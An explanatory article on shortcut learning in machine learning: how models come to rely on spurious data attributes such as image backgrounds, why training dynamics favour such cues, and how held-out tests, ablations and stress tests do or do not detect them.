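# Shortcut learning from spurious data attributes, and how held-out tests and ablation studies detect it

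## What shortcut learning is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model answers correctly on familiar data by using a feature that is not reliably connected to the answer. For example, a classifier meant to recognise cows may rely on grass, because most photographs of cows contain it. The classifier scores well on those photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected such failures from image recognition, language processing, game playing and hiring software, and argued that they are symptoms of a single problem.

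The best-known case of shortcut learning is Clever Hans, a horse in early 1900s Germany that appeared to read numbers and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the number on a card with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody did. He had been tapping until the questioner made a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the head. Questioners gave this cue in every ordinary performance, so more of those performances would not have revealed that Hans relied on it.

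### Training, validation and test data

A developer starts with a collection of examples, each with an input, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the answer the model should give. The developer splits the collection into a training set, a validation set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on the training set. Standard training minimises the average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer uses the validation set to make choices that the algorithm leaves open, such as when to stop training, and uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model will do on new examples.

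Most developers make this split at random. The three parts then come from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generated and selected all the examples. Any pattern in the collection, sensible or accidental, appears in each part in about the same proportion. If 95% of the cow photographs in the collection show grass, so will about 95% of those in the test set. A same-distribution (or "i.i.d.") test therefore measures how well a model handles new examples from the same distribution. In a shifted (or "out-of-distribution") test set, the relation between a cue such as grass and the label has been broken, reversed or otherwise changed.

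Papers mostly report accuracy, the share of correct answers. For models that output a score, many report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Stars, moons and four classes of rule

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer predicted shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location and almost nothing about shape.

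They use this toy problem to sort decision rules, meaning ways of getting from an input to an answer, into four nested classes. The first and widest class holds all possible rules, most of them useless. For example, "answer 'star' if the picture has a white pixel" fails because moons have white pixels too. The second class holds the rules that solve the training data. Some of these overfit, which means they give the right answer for every training picture, perhaps by memorising it, but fail on new pictures from the same distribution. The third class holds the rules that also pass a same-distribution test. In the toy problem, this class has at least three members, based on shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). The fourth class contains only the intended solution, shape, which still works when objects move or change size. Shortcuts are the rules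 that are in the third class but not the fourth.

A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data can detect overfitting, but it can't distinguish between rules based on shape, location and pixel count, because all three pass. Each shifted test rules out only some rules. For example, randomising sizes in the pictures would make the pixel-count rule fail but not the location rule. Passing a shifted test therefore shows only that the model doesn't rely on the shortcut that the test breaks.

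Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer, and only the person who set the task knows it was the intended one. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay by three of the same researchers, makes it its central point that location and shape are both valid solutions to the problem as posed, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer the one people prefer. The network's design also matters. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

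### A fact about data and a fact about a model

A spurious attribute is a property of the examples that correlates with the label in the collected data but may not do so where people will use the model. In cow photographs, grass is a spurious attribute, and the cow is the core feature, the property on which the model should base its answer. Both terms describe data and a task, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that a particular model has learned. The rule works on data like the training data and fails when the spurious attribute no longer correlates with the label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They write that a spurious correlation makes a shortcut possible, but the shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

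A strong correlation between a cue and a label in the data is reason to suspect that a model relies on the cue, but doesn't prove it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface cues that correlate with the labels in MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then made counterfactual edits, minimal changes that remove a cue without changing the correct label, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. Of two language models trained on the same pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with this cue as without it, but neither model relied on it.

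Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that when sorting bird photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious one.

Formal definitions of shortcut learning do not quite agree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part and requires two things of a shortcut. In training, the spurious part must carry information about the label beyond what the core part provides, so P(label | core, spurious) differs from P(label | core). In deployment, the two must be equal. Taken literally, this definition excludes the stars and moons example, because shape alone determines the label and location adds nothing once the shape is known. The example can still fit, because a network has to estimate shape from pixels and location adds information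 to an imperfect estimate. Steinmann and colleagues avoid this problem by counting any correlation between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task as spurious, even a perfect one. Their broader definition is safer for checking a model, because a perfect correlation is the hardest case, since no training example contradicts the shortcut.

### Waterbirds

Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, they put 95% of the birds of each type on the matching background and 5% on the other.

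Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, a group being the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

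Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. The training set contains few of them, and their backgrounds point to the wrong label. A rule that ignores the bird and labels images "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It gets every image in both minority groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it does worst, is zero.

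In the validation and test sets, half the images of each bird type have a water background and half have a land background. The same rule therefore scores exactly 50% on the test set, well below the 78% from answering "landbird" every time. Sagawa and colleagues balanced these sets because a random split would have left too few minority images for a reliable measurement. They could do this only because they were making the images themselves, and they warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data.

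Real networks rely on shortcuts to varying degrees, falling between the background rule and the intended one. When Sagawa and colleagues applied standard training to ResNet-50, a common image network, it reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% in its worst group. They weighted each group by its share of the training set, so the average estimates accuracy on a test set with the same distribution. The worst-group accuracy shows that the network learned something about birds, but the gap between the two figures shows that it still relied on the background.

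Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the dataset's labels are wrong, though they still count it among four standard benchmarks. Its images can also be unnatural, such as a gull cut out and pasted onto a bamboo forest. But researchers know what the shortcut is and how strong it is, which is almost never true of data collected in the wild.

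### Where spurious attributes come from

Some spurious correlations arise because things occur together in the world. Cows stand on grass and waterbirds swim, so even a representative sample of photographs would contain these correlations, and adding more data does not remove them. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations world-induced.

Recording equipment is a less visible source. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, examined about 40 million web images with camera data and found, for example, that pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Camera settings leave faint traces in the pixels that people do not notice but networks can detect. In medicine, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns of instruments and devices that accompany particular procedures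 or stages of disease, and chest X-rays can carry marks specific to one hospital. The hospital is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the input (how the scan looks) and how often each label occurs (how many patients have pneumonia).

The people who write or label the examples also have habits. Crowd workers wrote much of MultiNLI, and they used words such as "never" and "nothing" more often in the sentences they wrote as contradictions than in others.

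Finally, the choice of which cases to include in a dataset can create a spurious correlation. Suppose half of all waterbird photographs and half of all landbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. If a curator discards the unsigned waterbirds and the signed landbirds, the signature predicts the label perfectly. Selection doesn't change the label or attribute of any image, only how often they occur together. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats this as a separate mechanism from confounding and from cases in which the label causes the attribute, as when a worker who has to write a contradiction uses "never". The same problem can arise in collections of true and false news if the true articles come from different outlets than the false ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, cites earlier work by Schuster and colleagues in which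 detectors based on writing style got sharply worse once the source of a text no longer correlated with whether it was true.

The origin of an attribute gives some idea of when a shortcut based on it will fail. Most new photographs of cows will also show grass, so a model that relies on grass to identify cows will fail on the unusual ones. A shortcut based on a hospital's mark can stop working as soon as the model is used at another hospital.

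### Three kinds of ablation

To ablate is to remove one part of a system and measure what changes. With a trained model, one can remove part of the input, part of the training data, or part of the model.

An input ablation removes part of each example and leaves the model unchanged. *ExMap* includes a version of the Waterbirds test set without backgrounds. Pfungst similarly used large blinders to block the horse Hans's view of the questioner in some trials. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the drop. Ablations of images and text need the same care, because a hole in a picture may disrupt a model's predictions for reasons unrelated to the missing content. A partial-input baseline is a related test that uses a separate model, which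 receives only a part of the input that should not be enough to answer, such as the background alone.

In a training-data ablation, the experimenter changes the training data, trains again and compares the resulting models. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from the same web collection, with a weaker than usual, usual or stronger than usual association between camera data and subject matter. The type of camera interfered most with matching pictures by content in networks trained on the set with the strongest association. This kind of experiment links the shortcut to its cause in the data. It reveals less about a model already in use, because each run trains a new model.

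Ablating a component means disabling part of the trained model, such as a unit, a layer, or a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT associated with the cues it had relied on. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell by about 15 percentage points, presumably because those directions also carried information needed for the task. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, to choose what to erase. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, and the ablation then tests whether the model's answers depend on it.

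## Why training settles on the shortcut

A network could fit nearly all of the Waterbirds training set by using only the birds, yet standard training produces networks that rely partly on the background. This happens because a network learns a feature more quickly when using it lowers the loss more quickly, and training slows down once most examples have a low loss.

### A worked example

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows both effects. Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two input features. The core feature equals the label, so its size is always 1. The spurious feature has size 5 and matches the label's sign in 95% of examples. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

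The margin m is the label times this sum. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the model is more confident. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight). Ignoring its sign, the gradient from one example is

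label × input × 1/(1 + e^m).

The last factor is 0.5 at margin 0 and 0.018 at margin 4, so an example the model already fits well has almost no further influence.

Both weights start at zero, which makes every margin 0 and every factor 0.5. The average gradients are then:

- core feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- spurious feature: 0.5 × (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 5) = 2.25

After one step, the spurious weight is 4.5 times as large as the core weight. The spurious input is also 5 times as large, so the spurious feature moves the output 22.5 times as much. If both features had size 1, the core feature would have the larger gradient, 0.5 compared with 0.45.

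With a step size of 0.34, that single step gives the majority examples, where the two features agree, a margin of about 4. Their contribution to the core feature's gradient drops from 0.475 to 0.95 × 0.018 = 0.017. The minority examples, which the model now gets badly wrong, contribute another 0.049. The total is 0.066, about an eighth of its starting value, and the core feature is still far from outweighing the spurious one.

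The minority examples also push the spurious weight back down. In this tiny model, only the core feature can fit them, so the model eventually gets them right. But that takes about 70 steps, compared with one for the majority.

### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Real models have many more inputs, which give them another way to fit the exceptions. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar problem in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their data had a core feature of size 1 that was always right, a shortcut feature of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut feature was right only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the model got fewer than 40% of the test examples right, although it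 fitted every training example.

Each exception in the training set has its own random noise pattern, and the model can correct its answer by putting weight on that pattern. This doesn't help with new exceptions, and the model got only about 30% of those right.

More training doesn't help, because gradient descent moves a linear model towards the max-margin solution when the model can fit every training example. That solution gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights, which favours large features. To produce a margin of 1, a feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1, but a feature of size 10 needs only 0.1. Puli and colleagues proved that if the shortcut feature is large enough and there are few enough exceptions and enough noise inputs, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut feature than on the core feature. Their model had 300 weights for 1,000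 examples, so the problem doesn't require a model with more parameters than data.

### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be easy to learn because it has a simple relation to the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. A "linear" feature needs one piece because a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four pieces.

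"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" trained networks on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, in which the two classes alternate across five bands of values. Each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To see which features a trained network used, the paper shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which broke its relation to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 of the others at once made no difference. Networks trained on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck likewise used only the digit, although one of the architectures could reach 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

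Shah and colleagues then added noise to the linear feature so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while the 7-slab features still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data from the same distribution. When the researchers removed that feature from the training data, the same kinds of network learned the 7-slab features and scored 100%. So networks can learn a shortcut even when it predicts the training labels less accurately than the core feature does.

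Networks fail unusually completely on these datasets. Networks trained on real images often learn the core feature even when they don't use it. Experiments show this by retraining only the last layer, after which the network uses the feature.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a network with one hidden layer learns a simple spurious feature before the core feature. The core feature is whether two inputs have different signs, so neither is useful alone. The spurious feature is a third input, which the network learns exponentially fast. The large margins on the majority examples then suppress learning of the core feature. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even after roughly enough training to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent. The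 proof requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the spurious one.

### Gradient starvation

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) depends on the total margin, whichever feature produced it, so learning one feature reduces the gradient available for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two features of unequal strength in a simplified network whose learning of the two is coupled.

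One illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can bring its loss to zero by learning to follow the arrows, which leaves no gradient for learning chess. On this view, the shortcut does harm by preventing later learning.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins from growing so much that the gradient disappears. One test used Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images, and training with the penalty reached 68.4%. Both networks had learned the colour cue, since both scored 9.4% on blank images that showed only colour, but the penalised network had also learned enough about shape to classify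 most test digits correctly despite the misleading colour.

However, a quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so even perfect knowledge of the digits gives only 75% accuracy, and colour is the better predictor in training. A model would use colour there even without starvation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the loss on same-distribution test data. The researchers also tuned the penalty on the shifted test data, which a developer usually couldn't do.

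CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is closer to the Waterbirds case. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, which is visible in the picture, but blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

Gradient starvation can sometimes help. If the strongest features also work where people will use the model, keeping the network from learning weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

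### Predictive features and available features

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right at most that often, then made the shortcut feature more available by multiplying its size.

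Some reliance on the shortcut feature was justified, because it carried information that the core feature lacked. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on it than the best possible classifier would, on a scale from 0 (no excess reliance) to 1 (the maximum). One network scored 0.53. With enough amplification, networks favoured the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and adding layers increased the excess reliance.

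They also found that the image network ResNet-18, given images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, relied too much on the shape that covered more pixels, even when the colour of the smaller one was a better guide to the label. This may help explain results on Waterbirds, where the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks more accurate on birds with the "wrong" background.

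Hermann and colleagues also found little of this bias in linear models. With two features and no way to memorise exceptions, a linear model can offset a feature's size with a smaller weight, so size affects how soon it learns each feature but not the final answer. The logistic regression example above therefore favours the shortcut only for about the first 70 steps, and the core feature after that. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, noise inputs let a linear model fit the exceptions separately, and the advantage of size became permanent. For networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the mathematical analysis by Hermann and colleagues predicts a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

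### Why larger models can do worse on minority groups

An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that such models can do worse on minority groups. They used a reweighted loss, which gives every group the same total weight regardless of its size. On CelebA, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the examples in its worst group. Wide networks that fitted all the training data misclassified more than 60% of theirs, despite a lower average error.

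A small model cannot memorise the minority examples, and reweighting increases the loss from errors on them, so the model has to find a rule that works for every group. A large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the rest. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising.

In their synthetic data, a model has fewer examples to memorise if it uses the shortcut. The minority makes up 10% of the 3,000 training examples, and the spurious feature has almost no noise, so a model that uses it has to memorise about 300 examples. The core feature is much noisier. Even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of all examples wrong, which leaves about 480 to memorise. When the researchers made the majority and minority equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse.

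Reweighting loses its effect in large models because a model that fits every example has almost no loss left to reweight. When logistic regression fits every example, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin solution.

Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined standard training more broadly and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group. Among models pretrained on another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size. The effect of size on worst-group accuracy therefore depends on both the loss and pretraining.

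### Whether scale and pretraining remove the problem

Scale can mean a larger model or more training data, and recent evidence favours more data. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that learn from images and their captions. These models can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, without further training for the task, so any shortcut they use comes from pretraining.

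The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. Each UrbanCars image shows a city or country car on either kind of background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, so both the background and the object can mislead a model. The first two rows below give rank correlations, where 1 means the larger value always goes with the better score and 0 means no relation. The last row compares models that differ only in size.

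| | ImageNet | CelebA (one cue) | UrbanCars (two cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change from a larger model, in percentage points | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Choosing a larger model is an unreliable remedy. On UrbanCars, larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average fall of 4.2 points doesn't show that they are generally worse. Size was more strongly related to accuracy when both cues agreed with the car (0.52) than when both conflicted with it (0.16), which suggests that larger models get much of their advantage from using context better.

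Careful selection of training data may matter as well. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% in their worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two sets of models also differed in design, so these results don't support Sarridis and colleagues' claim that filtering alone explains the gap. The largest model they tested had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results don't directly show what happens in much larger systems.

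Experiments also find that making a language model larger can reduce its sensitivity to spurious features but does not eliminate it. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) tested how much irrelevant properties of retrieved documents, such as their format, affected the answers of Qwen2.5 models. Robustness generally rose with size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, but at 72 billion it fell for three of the five kinds of property.

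*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. All three had clearly learned accidental associations, such as using a particular format for a maths solution when the question included a character's backstory, and the smallest model followed them most consistently. Training on human preferences can also teach models spurious cues.

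The mechanism helps explain this pattern. More varied data can contain more cases where the cue and the label disagree, and pretraining can make the core feature easier to extract. Extra parameters alone add no such cases and make the existing ones easier to memorise.

Reasoning for longer at test time is another kind of scaling, and its effects are mixed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades from data that included study hours, a useful predictor, and features such as sleep and stress, which had little relation to the grades. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4 and some other models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. An analysis of the predictions linked the decline to models giving less weight to study hours and more to the less useful features.

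## What accuracy on a random held-out split can and cannot show

A model that relies on a shortcut can score well on a random held-out split, but that score is still a reliable estimate of the model's accuracy on new examples from the same distribution.

### The guarantee

Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n independent examples that played no part in building it. Let a be the model's accuracy on these examples and A its accuracy over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

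P(|a − A| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 examples. The developer can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. This margin holds whatever the true accuracy is. For a model with accuracy near 95%, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

The guarantee covers a single model chosen without looking at the test set. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, warns that when a developer tests 20 models on the same examples, at least one may get a misleading score by luck. If the developer fixed all 20 in advance, widening the margin from 1.4 to 1.8 points would cover them all. That correction fails if the developer uses earlier scores to design later models, although the textbook adds that the theoretical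 worst case may be too pessimistic in practice.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any fixed model, whether it recognises birds, relies on the background or guesses at random, so it gives no information about accuracy on a different distribution. A million test examples would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but if 95% of them had the matching background, the developer would still not know the model's accuracy when only half of the examples have it.

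### Average accuracy as a weighted sum

Average accuracy is the sum of the accuracies in each group, weighted by the group's share of the data:

average accuracy = Σ (share of group g × accuracy in group g)

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the training and deployment distributions as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. A test set from the training distribution estimates average accuracy only for the training proportions. If the proportions can change in any way, the lowest possible average is the worst-group accuracy, because a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it. This assumes that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. A hospital with an unfamiliar scanner adds a new group, and the old test data contain no examples of it.

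Small groups barely affect average accuracy. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 of the 4,795 images, or 1.2%, show waterbirds on land. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that misclassified every such image would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy, which is less than the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 examples.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that standard training can teach a simplified two-layer image network the spurious feature and almost nothing about the core feature. In this extreme case, test accuracy equals the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. A score of 95% would measure the strength of the correlation in the dataset, but a developer could mistake it for skill at the task.

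### How validation can select the wrong model

Suppose a developer trains two models on data in which a cue matches the label 95% of the time. Model A relies heavily on the cue, and model B ignores it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the cue matches the label | 99% | 94% |
| Accuracy where it does not | 20% | 94% |
| Average when the cue matches 95% of the time | 95.05% | 94% |
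| Average when the cue matches 50% of the time | 59.5% | 94% |

Model A's validation accuracy is 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 20 = 95.05%, so a developer who picks the model with the higher score picks A. More validation data from the same distribution would only make the developer more certain of that choice. Yet the two models tie if the cue matches 93.7% of the time instead of 95%, and B is more accurate at any rate below that.

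A is the better choice if the proportions stay the same and only the average matters. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) notes that robust models often lose accuracy on majority groups, and argues against discarding shortcut features altogether. Its proposed method chooses a model for each input based on the models' confidence. On four datasets, this gave 2–5% lower average regret (the shortfall from the best available choice) than using only robust models or combining models in other ways.

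### Early stopping and tuning

Developers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates, and save several versions of each model during training. Early stopping keeps the version with the best validation score. If the validation set has the same 95% correlation, choosing settings or versions by validation score favours models like A. A one-point gain in accuracy on the examples where the cue matches offsets a 19-point loss on the others, because 0.95/0.05 = 19.

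Early stopping can also end training before the model learns the core feature. In the earlier logistic regression example, accuracy reached 95% after one step, but the model needed about 70 steps to get the minority examples right. A developer who stopped after ten steps without improvement in validation accuracy would keep a model that got every minority example wrong.

Yang and colleagues trained models with many different methods and compared stopping rules against an ideal rule that picks the point of highest worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets of images, text and medical records, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 15.0 points lower than under the ideal rule. On CelebA the gap was 18.6 points. Stopping at the highest overall AUROC reduced the average gap to 8.4 points.

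A simple alternative that uses worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the model predicts worst, lost only 1.8 points and needs no information about the spurious attribute. However, several of the six datasets have one label much rarer than another, and the rule helps with that problem directly. It would not help with models A and B if the cue were equally reliable for both labels, because A would score 95.05% on each label and still beat B. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose main problem is a spurious correlation, the two rules differed by only 0.4 points.

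These results show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the worst group, but they don't show that shortcuts cause all 15 points. If the developer knows the groups, choosing a model by worst-group accuracy addresses the problem more directly, although that choice is noisy when the minority groups are small.

### Models with equal scores

In the example above, relying on the cue raises the validation score, but a shortcut can also go unnoticed when a model without it would score just as well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial parameters, then determine which of these models a developer gets.

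This can happen even without a neural network, as a model of an epidemic shows. In the model, an infected person infects others at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, when almost everyone is susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.3 both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts a peak with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second predicts about 40%.

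D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained each system several times, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the models had similar held-out scores. Then they applied stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test does not isolate. These included tests on subgroups and shifted data, and tests that edited an input to see whether the answer changed.

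| Task | Models trained | Held-out score | Result of the stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs with ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated photographs: 19.7% on average, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs with a larger network, BiT | 30 | 86.2% on average, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% on average, standard deviation 1.9 points |
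| Deciding whom a pronoun refers to, with BERT | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with gender statistics for occupations: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are, with BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with gender statistics for occupations: 0.3 to 0.7 |

The two BERT results are the most relevant to shortcuts. The researchers measured how much each model's output depended on gender when a sentence mentioned an occupation, then compared this with the share of women who work in that occupation. Some models followed the statistics much more closely than others did. How closely a model followed them was only weakly correlated with its accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.08 for pronouns and 0.21 for sentence similarity).

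One hundred BERT models trained on MultiNLI all scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. The researchers also ran them on HANS, a test in which two sentences can share many words without the second following from the first. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so picking the model with the best ordinary score would be little better than picking at random for finding one that does well on HANS.

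Researchers trained ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina. AUROC varied more between the networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images from that camera didn't easily explain the difference. Evidence from a skin-disease system was weaker. Accuracy varied more between models for two skin types, but chance could easily explain one of these results.

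Another system used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in 15 versions, which differed in their random seed or type of recurrent unit. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times.

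Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic data. Each model used a different selection of variants from groups of closely correlated ones. The models did about equally well on British people in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135.

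The study probably understates how much equally accurate models can differ, since most of its comparisons changed only the seed. Not every difference is evidence of a shortcut. For example, a network may fail on pixelated photographs because it can't extract the core feature from them. Either way, a developer has to repeat the stress tests after retraining, even if the data and code haven't changed.

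When underspecification leaves several models with the same held-out score, developers can choose the one that relies least on a shortcut without losing performance on ordinary data. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney system's input, and its held-out performance stayed the same.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and leakage

People sometimes confuse shortcut learning with overfitting and leakage, which also make a model look better than it is. A random split reveals overfitting. Leakage occurs when training or testing uses information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction, and it can inflate the held-out score.

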